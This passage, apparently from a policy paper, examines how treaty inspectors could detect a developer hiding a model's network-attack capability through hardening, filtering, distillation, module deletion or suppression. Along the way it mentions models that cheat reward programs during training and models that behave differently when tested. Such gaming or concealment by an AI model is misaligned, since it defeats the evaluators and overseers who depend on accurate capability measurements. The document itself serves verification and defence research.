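$s(C^{+})$ is the score of $C^{+}$ after the inspectors fine-tune it, and $\delta$ is a margin for any skill they failed to bring out. The first step holds if $F$ descends from C and the repeated training includes everything that improved A's model. The second holds if $C^{+}$ responds normally to fine-tuning.

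Developers branch their own runs for ordinary reasons. Apollo Research describes how a developer may find that a model has learned to cheat the scoring program during reinforcement learning, fix the program, and restart from before the cheating began. Banaei and colleagues showed with OLMo 2 that outsiders can also rerun a later stage of training if they have the full record.

In the running example, suppose A spent its last week on both hardening and reinforcement learning in network attacks. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100, on which the treaty's limit is 50.

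| Model | Before the inspectors' fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted model | 12 | 21 |
| C, the day-53 checkpoint | 30 | 41 |
| $C^{+}$, which is C with the later training repeated and no hardening | 55 | 63 |

If B tested only the submitted model, it would report a score of 21. Testing C would double that estimate, but A would still be under the limit. Only the repeated training shows that A's methods produce a model well above the limit. If $C^{+}$ had scored 44, B could reasonably have concluded that A had complied, as long as the margin was less than 6 points and C was the right file.

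Branching also makes up for B's limited expertise. Redwood points out that testers who stand in for an adversary have to be at least as capable as that adversary. A hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for a lone terrorist, but B's inspectors can't plausibly do the same for all of A's engineers, who know the model better and may have unpublished methods for improving it. When the inspectors repeat A's training, they use A's methods, so they don't need to be as skilled as A's engineers.

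### What can go wrong with a branch, and what it costs

The inspectors have to distinguish the hardening from the rest of the training. This is easy if A did them one after the other. But a single update to the weights can serve several purposes, as in TAR, where one part of the loss function blocks fine-tuning and another preserves general ability. A could use the second part to teach the model network attacks. B would then need to read the training code and decide which terms to delete, and A could give a hardening term an innocent name. Bowen and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without the refusals, and the developer has to build a helpful-only model specially.

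Reinforcement learning also never repeats exactly once the inspectors have changed something, because the model produces its own training data. Without the hardening, $C^{+}$ will try different attacks, earn different scores and learn different things. A has no declared checkpoint that $C^{+}$ should match, so nobody can check the result by comparison, and one unlucky run could leave the ceiling too low. B would want several runs and should use the highest score. However, B only needs a model about as capable as A's, so small inaccuracies matter less than they would in an exact repetition. One example is the rough start the branch may have if A kept C's weights but not the optimizer state.

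The amount of compute needed depends on how much training A did after C. For the first large Olmo 3 model, everything after pretraining took about a fifth of the total time. For ZGCM-1, midtraining used 600 billion tokens, an eighth of the total up to that point. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, that midtraining took about $2.7\times10^{22}$ operations. At the speeds the team reports for its shortest and longest texts, this would take roughly 13,000 to 36,000 processor-hours, or three to eight days on the 192 processors in its published set-ups.

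Testing a leading model would cost far more. Repeating A's last week of training could take up to seven days on as many processors as A used, and three runs could take three weeks. A would not want its weights to leave the country, so the work would probably happen in A's own data centre, on machines that A would rather use for something else.

B can save compute by fine-tuning C first. If C already exceeds the limit, the inspectors don't need a branch. If it doesn't, they could collect the high-scoring rollouts from A's later reinforcement learning and fine-tune C on those, which takes much less compute than having the model generate new ones. A high score would be informative, but B would still need the full branch after a low score, because this fine-tuning may not reproduce everything that A's model learned.

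Branching as late as possible before the hardening starts also helps, because B then has less training to repeat. Searching for that starting point therefore saves money as well as testing A's story. But a checkpoint just before the apparent drop may already contain some hardening, too little to show up in the scores. B could step back a day or two and pay for the extra training.

None of this helps if C comes from a different, weaker model, because the inspectors would repeat A's training on a poor starting point and get a ceiling that is too low. A similar score on ordinary tests would not rule this out, since *DANGERLENS* found that checkpoints that behave alike can respond differently to the same training. B has to check the training record separately to establish C's ancestry.

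### The owner still has the checkpoint

A still has C after the inspection, along with the data and code to train it further, so if the inspectors could make $C^{+}$ in a week, A could too. A could fairly object that $C^{+}$ did not exist until the inspectors made it, but that objection applies only to the submitted file.

B should therefore care less about the submitted model than about the best model that A could deploy from what it has kept. If $W_i$ is each checkpoint that A still holds, and $W_i^{+}$ is that checkpoint after any further training that A could quickly give it, the figure B needs is

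$$u_A=\max_i\; s(W_i^{+})$$

plus the same margin for skill that the inspectors failed to bring out. Even perfect hardening of the submitted model would leave this number unchanged. In the invented example it is at least 63, whether A hardened its model to deceive B or to protect it from thieves.

Companies already keep more and less restricted versions of the same system. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. An outsider who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about what those partners could do with Mythos 5 in those fields.

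Stored checkpoints also endanger A. Bowen and colleagues list them as a security risk because a thief who steals weights saved before the safety measures were added has no safeguards to defeat. A government might harden its deployed model in good faith, and a criminal group or a third state might then steal C.

B's options after a high score depend on the wording of the treaty. In the example, the two states agreed not to deploy a model above the limit, so A could reply that C is only a file in storage. B would then need a way to know that A isn't running it. The treaty could instead forbid A to possess such a model, but then A would have to delete C, and B could not easily confirm that no copy survived. Deleting C would also destroy the checkpoint that B's inspectors need.

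## When is there no unhardened checkpoint to test?

In the cases so far, A trained its model normally and hardened it afterwards, so an unhardened checkpoint existed and B only had to find it. But a developer can also control what a model learns from the start of training, and then B may learn no more from the oldest checkpoint than from the newest. Researchers have published four ways to do this, all meant to prevent misuse. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train a new model to imitate one whose dangerous knowledge has been suppressed, gather the knowledge in one part of the network and later delete that part, or suppress the knowledge at intervals throughout pretraining. B would need different records in each case.

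### Material the model never saw

Filtering the data is the simplest method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about potentially dangerous biology. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

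The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests and much worse on hazardous biology. They resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as long as models protected after training did. If A had filtered its data like this, a low score could be an accurate measure of its ability. Every checkpoint in the lineage would score low, and there would be no hidden skill for fine-tuning to recover.

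But a filtered model can learn the missing subject cheaply from the text that the filter removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars in processor time. They also trained their own models to predict missing amino acids in proteins, much as a language model predicts words, and left out every viral protein. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost at most 79 dollars. By the usual rule of thumb, the fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computation used in pretraining.

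The text is harder to get than the processor time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents they used and the matching test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. A would have much less trouble, because it has already found the relevant documents with its own filter and can keep them.

B should therefore ask for the filter's code and settings and the documents it removed, and then fine-tune the submitted model on those documents. This gives B an estimate of what A could quickly build from what it has kept. A could reasonably object that this would give a rival a ready-made set of documents that teach how to attack networks. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution. The inspectors could instead run the fine-tuning on A's machines and leave the documents there.

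B also has to check the data that A kept. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model trained without filtering needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model. It needed about 1/30 to match the model trained with whole documents filtered out.

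In one version of this method, the medical words stay in the data and the model reads them as context, but the software ignores them when it adjusts the weights. If A did this with network attacks, inspectors who searched the documents would find plenty on the subject and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned it. To avoid this mistake, they would need the training code and a list of the tokens it skipped.

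Filtering also has limits that matter when the capability is a practical skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

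Attacking networks is a skill, rather than a set of facts or a tendency. It depends on ordinary programming, which A would be unlikely to filter out, and a model could practise attacks in reinforcement learning without having read about them. B would therefore also need the tasks and rollouts from reinforcement learning, and should test the model with technical manuals in the prompt.

### A new model trained on another model's answers

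In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation also makes the removal of knowledge much harder to undo.

They began with a small model trained on English and Korean, and another trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical, and trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model too. Then they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other two learned it slowly and at about the same speed. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division instead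 of Korean. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though one still has knowledge that the other never had.

In practice, a developer has no teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted knowledge. The researchers therefore suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with ordinary unlearning methods and used the result as the teacher. Students trained from scratch to imitate this teacher copied its behavior but not its remaining knowledge of Korean. They relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

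If A submitted such a student, B could test every checkpoint back to the random starting weights without finding the skill. The teacher had the skill before the unlearning, so B needs the teacher's checkpoints too. A provision that covered only the checkpoints from which the submitted weights descend would miss these, because the student inherits no weights from its teacher. The provision should cover every model whose outputs A used in training.

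A full training transcript should reveal a declared teacher, because the code has to load the teacher or read its stored predictions, and the student's data includes those predictions. The original documents don't reliably show what the student learned, since it may have processed text about network attacks while learning only the teacher's deliberately bad predictions for it. Distillation is common, so finding a teacher isn't evidence of cheating. But if the teacher belongs to another company, B would have to approach that company, as it would for a borrowed base model.

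Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. The student is an exact copy of the teacher when $\alpha$ is 0 and keeps none of the teacher's weights when $\alpha$ is 1. At its strongest setting, the method was as hard to undo as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation. Inspectors with both files could probably see that the student's starting weights resembled the teacher's. A would also have to pay for most of a second training run, which would be hard to overlook.

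### Knowledge in a part that the owner deletes

Normally, each piece of training data can change any weight in a model, so knowledge of a subject spreads across the network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed applying a mask that depends on the data during training, so that text on a chosen subject changes only chosen weights. The developer can later delete those weights and most of the knowledge with them.

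In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, and set their weights to zero after training. It then took 350 steps of fine-tuning for the model to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also took 350 steps, while one that had undergone ordinary unlearning took only 50.

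A newer version, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject to every layer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, write the output of a layer as

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on. The other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. Switching a module off removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering the training data would have, and switching it back on restored that knowledge. The results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the test of resistance to fine-tuning was mild, using only about half a million tokens,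 and nobody knows how well the separation survives later training such as reinforcement learning.

B is better off here than with a distilled student, because the capable model exists in the same lineage until A deletes part of it. To test the full model, B has to ask for the weights from before any deletion, with every module included and switched on. Four modules can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations, but B could start with all of them on, since Roland and colleagues found that this did not weaken performance on individual subjects.

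A could hand over checkpoints with the modules already removed, so inspectors should compare the files with the model design in the training code. A block of zeros, or a file smaller than the design implies, would mean something is missing. The optimizer state can also provide a clue, because GRAM keeps a separate one for the core and for each module.

The labels on A's data would only partly show what a deleted module contained. Once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on its subject. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, a model with its modules off predicted the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With data filtering, the model did about as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. A malware module could therefore contain far more knowledge than the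 documents labelled "malware", so B would have to test the module itself.

Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, says it has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. B should still ask about deleted parts, because looking for them takes very little effort.

### Suppression from the first step of training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mixed suppression into pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. They did this throughout pretraining, so every checkpoint after the first few dozen steps had undergone suppression.

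They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each one needed to match an ordinary model of the same size at predicting such papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Filtered data only | Filtered data, then unlearning after training | Filtered data with suppression throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
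| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, fine-tuning took about twenty times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression did little harm to general ability. But the fine-tuning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what that model saw in pretraining, which B's inspectors could easily manage. The gap between suppression and filtering alone grew with model size, and nobody has tried the method on anything close to a leading model, so B can't assume that fine-tuning would stay this easy.

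Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting suppression later in training. In the 521-million-weight model, suppression from the first step gave about 85% of the resistance they got by starting 60% of the way through, and it did less damage to the model's ability in biology. An owner would therefore lose little by starting at once, so B shouldn't count on finding a long run of unhardened checkpoints at the beginning.

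The score after fine-tuning might stay low at every checkpoint, with no sudden drop to find. The transcript would still show clear signs of suppression, because the code would include the reversed training steps and the data would include the documents used for them. The method works best with a second optimizer state, used only for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used one state for both kinds of step, the suppression looked stronger at first, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A full checkpoint would therefore probably contain two optimizer states, which is another reason for B to refuse checkpoints that contain only the weights.

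Even after finding the suppression, B would have no clean checkpoint to branch from. Repeating the run without the reversed steps would mean starting from the random weights and using as much compute as the original training. Before doing that, B could fine-tune the submitted model on the documents A had removed or used for suppression, for much longer than usual. It could also train a few small models by A's recipe, with and without the reversed steps, to estimate how much difference those steps make. Applying that estimate to a model a thousand times larger would take a lot of guesswork.

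### Did the model never learn, or is it hiding what it learned?

Low scores at every checkpoint can mean either that the model never learned to attack networks or that the skill is hidden. B needs to know which is true. A model that never learned the skill needs more training before it can exceed the limit. If the skill is hidden, A may already have a model over the limit and need only enter a password or restore a deleted module to use it.

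Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the skill can help, because A can't claim that B taught it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while models whose biology knowledge had only been suppressed after training quickly recovered it. A higher score from A's model after similar fine-tuning would be good evidence of a hidden skill. B would learn much less if the score did not rise, because this test may not work on a model suppressed from the first step.

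The speed of relearning is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could use it to tell their models apart, but they had a model of the same size that lacked the knowledge for comparison. Without one, B wouldn't know what counts as slow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a billion-weight model trained on filtered data needed 0.1 million tokens to catch up. Shilov and colleagues' much smaller filtered models needed 85 to 92 million, and O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to about 300 million. These researchers used different texts and measures of recovery, so their figures can't be compared directly. Slow relearning also can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, since suppression made relearning twenty times slower than filtering alone did.

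B would do better to combine the test results with A's records:

| What B examines | If the model never learned | If the model is hiding what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with the filter and the code that uses it | Little on network attacks, or only text that the software skipped | Text on network attacks that the software used normally |
| Prediction error on security texts at each checkpoint | High throughout | Usually falls, and may rise again later |
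| Reinforcement learning tasks and rollouts | No successful attacks | Successful attacks, perhaps followed by a sudden decline |
| Model design compared with the saved weights | Nothing missing | Possibly a missing or zeroed part |

Rollouts are probably the most useful of these records. If a saved rollout shows the model breaking into a practice network on day 40, B knows without any fine-tuning that the model had that ability then. B would then have good reason to distrust a checkpoint from day 41 that could not do the same. The lack of such a rollout is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, since A may never have given it such a task.

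The table leaves the two hardest cases unresolved. A distilled student may never have learned the skill, although A still has the teacher that did. If A suppressed the skill throughout training, the records would show what A did to the model but not how much the model knows. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models lack medical knowledge or store it in a form that is slow to recover. They suggest that a large model trained on unfiltered data might keep the knowledge despite the suppression. If B found reversed training steps on network attacks alongside ordinary training on the same subject, it should treat the skill as hidden until A shows otherwise.

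An honest owner also has a reason to keep these records. If A did filter its data, every checkpoint will score low, and B may suspect hardening. A can respond by showing B the filter, the removed documents and the data it trained on, provided that B can check that they are genuine and that A has declared every teacher and training run.

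## What would an inspection provision have to require?

A can show B its old checkpoints, its data filter or its rollouts only if it still has them. A developer short of disk space may delete most of its checkpoints, keep weights without the optimizer state, and discard rollouts after training on them. If the treaty only gave B a right to see A's training records, A could comply by handing over whatever was left. The provision must therefore require A to create and keep a specified record, starting on the first day of training.

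B would also want the duty to cover every organisation on A's territory that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, including A's armed forces. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose inspections of AI developers that would include interviews, code reviews and audits of training transcripts. They expect that a state might cheat by doctoring its logs, or by doing the work in an organisation that it has not registered as an AI developer.

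### Which files A would have to keep

Different kinds of hardening leave B dependent on different files, so the list is long.

| What A keeps | What B needs it for |
|---|---|
| Weights at every checkpoint | Testing and fine-tuning the model as it was at that point |
| Optimizer state, including any second one | Resuming training exactly, and spotting suppression during pretraining |
| Training data in order, the documents that A filtered out, and a list of any tokens the software skipped | Repeating A's later training, and fine-tuning on what the model missed |
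| Code, settings and random seeds, with the date of each change | Separating hardening from other training, and noticing deleted modules |
| Reinforcement learning tasks, rollouts and scores | Evidence of what the model could do on a given day |
| Reward models and scoring programs | Repeating reinforcement learning without the hardening |
| Every teacher or merged model, with its own record | Finding skills that the submitted model's own lineage doesn't show |
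| Prompts, tools and other software that A runs the model with | Testing the model at the strength at which A would use it |

The provision would have to cover the reward models and scoring programs, which score rollouts during reinforcement learning. If B branches from an old checkpoint, the branched model will produce new rollouts that A never scored, so B can't continue the training without these tools.

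How often A must save a checkpoint depends on how quickly a model can learn the forbidden skill. Suppose A saved one checkpoint a week. It could spend five days teaching its model to attack networks and two days hardening it, and no checkpoint would contain the skill without the hardening. The interval between checkpoints should be shorter than the time it takes to teach the skill. OLMo 2 1B's rapid gain in midtraining suggests that this time may be short.

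The treaty could set the interval in computation instead of days, since A could otherwise fit more training into each interval by using more processors. However, post-training often uses much less computation than pretraining but can change a model a great deal in a few hours. A should therefore also save a checkpoint at the start and end of every stage, after a set number of updates in reinforcement learning, and whenever it changes the loss function, merges models or branches the run.

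### Why A must commit to its files during training

A could keep every file and still alter some of them before anyone asked. Cryptographic hashes let B detect this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives it too. On day 53, A computes the hash of its checkpoint and sends it to B, which learns nothing about the weights from it. If B later asks for the checkpoint, its inspectors hash the file A produces and compare the two strings, which won't match if A has changed even one weight.

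A hash that A computed on the day of the inspection would be useless to B. By then A would know how well the hardening had worked and which checkpoint B wanted. It could take a weaker model from another project, or harden a copy of the day-53 checkpoint, and hash that file instead. If A had to submit the hash on day 53, it would need the false file ready by then, before seeing how its final week turned out. B might ask for any checkpoint, so A would need convincing false versions of many of them. A deadline of a few hours for submitting each hash would be much better than one of a week, which would give A time to finish the hardening and then decide what to hash.

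*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, includes a rule of this kind among those that rival states might agree on. Developers would report AI systems during and after training. They would also give at least one independent governing body commitments to every checkpoint and to the training data used between checkpoints, without revealing either. The rule also covers the software that a developer builds around a model to make it more capable.

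The hashes can form a chain, so that A cannot later insert or remove a checkpoint. One way to do this is

$$c_i = H\big(c_{i-1}\,\|\,H(W_i)\,\|\,H(O_i)\,\|\,H(D_i)\,\|\,H(M_i)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins strings end to end. $W_i$ and $O_i$ are the weights and optimizer state at checkpoint $i$, $D_i$ is the data used since the previous checkpoint, and $M_i$ is the code and settings. Each commitment $c_i$ contains the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later one. Because each file has its own hash inside the entry, A can hand over the weights without revealing the data.

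A can divide the data in the same way. It hashes each batch, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. This is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a batch was among a million, A reveals that batch and about 20 hashes, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. A should add a random number to each batch before hashing it. Otherwise, B could guess what a batch contains, hash its guess and see whether the strings match.

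A can commit to its code, settings, pretraining data and random seed before a segment of training begins, because it already knows them. This stops it from searching afterwards for a seed or data order that would explain a suspicious result. But it can hash rollouts only once the model produces them, so it would have to do that during training. In Cankaya's design, both sides record for themselves when each hash arrives, so neither has to trust the other's clock.

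Early commitment stops A from changing its files later, but A could still have committed to false files from the start. To check for this, inspectors have to compare the files with each other and re-execute part of the training. Models that A trained before joining the treaty are a bigger gap, because A can't hash their records until the day it joins, and by then it has had time to alter them.

### Storing the record

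A large model's checkpoints take up a lot of space. With one trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes. A full checkpoint, at about fourteen bytes per weight, takes up 14 terabytes. For 500 checkpoints over A's sixty-day run, this gives

$$500\times 2\text{ TB}=1\text{ PB}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 500\times 14\text{ TB}=7\text{ PB}$$

where a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The rest of the record is small by comparison. Ten trillion tokens of training data, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 40 terabytes. A hundred million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each would take up 8. The 500 commitments in the chain would take up only 16 kilobytes.

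Storing 7 petabytes would cost about 1.7 million dollars a year at 20 dollars per terabyte per month, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage. That is about 0.35% of the cost of Llama 3's 16,000 processors, which would have been 480 million dollars at an assumed 30,000 dollars each. Cankaya thinks that states and companies will accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A could therefore hardly cite cost as a reason not to keep full checkpoints.

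If A still objected, B could accept weights alone for most checkpoints and give up re-running training from those. If A kept the full state at every tenth checkpoint and weights alone at the others, the total would fall from 7 petabytes to 1.6. The shortest stretch of training that inspectors could repeat exactly would then be 29 hours instead of three. Cankaya would also let an owner recreate a file instead of storing it, as long as the result matches the hash. This works only if A can repeat its training bit for bit.

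A would hold the files on its own territory and B would hold only the hashes. A would have to keep the files for as long as it used the model or anything descended from it, and for some years afterward. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires states to keep, for at least five years, accounting records of their nuclear material and operating records for the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare these records with what they find on site.

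Keeping checkpoints for years also means guarding them against theft. The two states could store the archive in a locked room that both have sealed. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency's inspectors already use seals with unique identifiers to show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material. B could tell from the seals if A had taken a file out of the archive, but not if A had copied the file before storing it.

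### When inspectors may ask for a file

Wasil and colleagues describe regular inspections, permanent monitoring, and short-notice inspections when one side suspects the other. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. A similar limit on inspections would be workable for AI, but the same limit on files would be too low, because inspectors could need 44 files to find where the hardening began.

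B should be able to name the checkpoints it wants and also to draw some at random. Random draws are a good way of discouraging A from quietly deleting files. If A had deleted 10 of its 500 checkpoints and B asked for 50 at random, B would have about a 65% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. Cankaya relies on the same reasoning. A state that wants to cheat in secret will be deterred if

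$$p\cdot L > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, $L$ is what the state would lose by it, and $G$ is what it hopes to gain. A rival state has much more to lose from exposure than a computer hacker who can simply try again, so inspectors don't have to open every file.

In Cankaya's system, an owner fails an inspection outright if it can't produce a file or if the file doesn't match its hash. He notes that a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray changing one bit on a disk. If B treated every mismatch as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse, but if it excused every one, A could blame all its missing files on faulty disks. B could reduce the problem by requiring A to keep two copies in different places and to hash each checkpoint in small blocks. A damaged bit would then spoil only one block of a 14-terabyte file, and A could replace that block from the second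 copy. The states would still need to agree on how to handle the remaining cases. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common.

### How much access the inspectors need

Apollo Research divides access into three tiers in its proposal for third-party assessments of training runs. The proposal is about AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and about evaluators working with a company's consent, but the tiers are also useful for inspections between states.

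In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data or the code. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the model's outputs, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets evaluators follow up on what they find.

A data inspection covers what went into training. Apollo lists the material roughly in order of sensitivity, starting with the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning tasks and reward models, and finally rollouts. Evaluators need rollouts to learn what the model did during training, since it may behave differently in a test. To interpret the rollouts, they also need to know things like how the developer calculates rewards and discards bad attempts.

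In a process review, the developer would share a log of its decisions. Whenever it branched the run, added data or replaced a scoring program, it would record what it had seen and how it responded. Apollo expects developers to accept a process review much more easily than a data inspection.

If A finished teaching its model before starting to harden it, B needs only the first tier plus permission to fine-tune, which Apollo's proposal doesn't mention. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning in the deepest of their levels of model access, along with examining a model's internal activity. B would therefore need very deep access to an old model, but no access to A's data.

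If A taught and hardened the model at the same time, B also needs the second tier, because it has to repeat the teaching without the hardening. B needs the data for this, but its inspectors can run the training software on the data without reading most of it. They do have to read enough of the code to find and remove the hardening. B also needs the second tier when A filtered its data, used a teacher or suppressed the skill throughout pretraining.

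A process review would require few resources and would help B decide where to look first. But A writes the log, and a state hiding a model's skill would be unlikely to record that it had begun hardening the model. The log becomes more useful if A has to commit to each entry on the day it writes it, because B can then compare the entries with the checkpoints and the code.

B can start all of this before A finishes the model. Apollo points out that evaluators can assess a training run while it continues, so assessments need not delay a release. B could test the day-20 checkpoint on day 21. If A had begun hardening unusually early, B would have forty days to investigate instead of a week or two at the end.

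### Can A let inspectors in without giving away its secrets?

A's best argument against these requirements is that B is a rival. B could use an inspection to steal the weights, copy A's training methods or look for weaknesses in A's systems. An inspection would also expose some of B's secrets, since B's inspectors have to bring good examples of network attacks to fine-tune on. If A saw those examples, it could learn new attacks or harden its next model against fine-tuning on them.

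Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk. An owner can protect it by keeping the inspection on its own machines and limiting how fast data can leave them. At one megabit per second, smuggling out the 2 terabytes of weights in A's checkpoint would take about six months. Other secrets, such as an unusual model design or a better way of calculating rewards, fit into a few sentences, so limiting data transfer can't protect them once an inspector has read them.

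The simplest protection is for the owner to run the tests itself. For data inspections, Apollo suggests that the evaluator send the developer instructions for a grading model, which reads the data and returns only scores. This might be enough between a company and an auditor it has hired, but it is much too weak between rival states, because A could run the tests on another model or invent the scores, and would also see B's tests.

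Inspectors could instead work on A's premises. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators can fine-tune a model through a controlled connection without holding its weights. They also list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, reading rooms and escorts. But they warn that a model's outputs can reveal some of its design. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A should therefore withhold those probabilities from people outside a sealed room unless B has a good reason to see them.

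Cankaya proposes an isolated evaluation room inside the owner's data centre, with computers from both sides. Applied to a checkpoint, an inspection would go roughly like this:

1. B sends in the hashes of the files it wants to examine, over a connection that carries data in one direction only.
2. A supplies the files.
3. A's computer and B's computer each check the files against the hashes and run the same tests.
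4. The two computers compare results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. A's equipment retransmits the agreed result, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light signal. B's computer receives a copy, so it can check that A has not changed the result.

Neither side has to trust a chip the other made. This is a major advantage, because nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. B's computer could still leak a little information to B by deliberately disagreeing, since B would learn something from the missing result. Cankaya would therefore limit how many failures each side may have before the other investigates.

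A result can contain very little information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits. A hundred-word explanation of a trade secret is about 4,800 bits, so smuggling it out of the room through the scores would take more than 700 reports. If each report showed only whether the model was above the treaty's limit, it would take 4,800. Limiting results in this way protects short secrets as well as long ones, provided that no person reads the files.

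The design is a working draft, though, and Cankaya published it partly so that specialists would point out mistakes. He designed it mainly for repeating small samples of a data centre's work. Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-weight model would need at least 14 terabytes of fast memory, or about 140 processors with 100 gigabytes each, and twice that if both sides did it separately. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning would need little more than 2 terabytes. The two sides might also end up with slightly different models, so they would have to control the order of the arithmetic or compare rounded scores. Repeating a whole week of A's training would be too much for such a room, and would probably have to be done on A's main machines under weaker protection.

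Secrets are hardest to protect when inspectors read the code. Apollo says that non-disclosure agreements usually protect short secrets, and points out that financial auditors routinely see confidential information and chip factories handle designs from competing customers. But an auditor who leaks can be sued and will lose clients, whereas B's government might reward an inspector who brought home A's methods.

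If B has already narrowed the start of the hardening to a few hours, its inspectors need to read only the code changes from around that time. Cankaya also plans for AI programs that would examine files inside the sealed room and report only a verdict. A might write its code to mislead such a program. But A has already committed to the code and has to keep it, so A would also have to mislead any better program, developed by then, that B uses to examine the code years later.

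The two states could practise on an old model first. Apollo suggests this for companies, because the secrets of an outdated training run are worth much less. In a trial, A would learn what leaks, and B would learn which of the requested files it needs.

### What existing rules and pledges cover

The closest existing rules are domestic. They give a regulator or auditor access to a company under the regulator's jurisdiction, where refusal can lead to fines or lawsuits. Several could give access to an intermediate checkpoint that a developer happens to have kept, but none of the provisions discussed here expressly requires a developer to keep one or to submit its hash during training.

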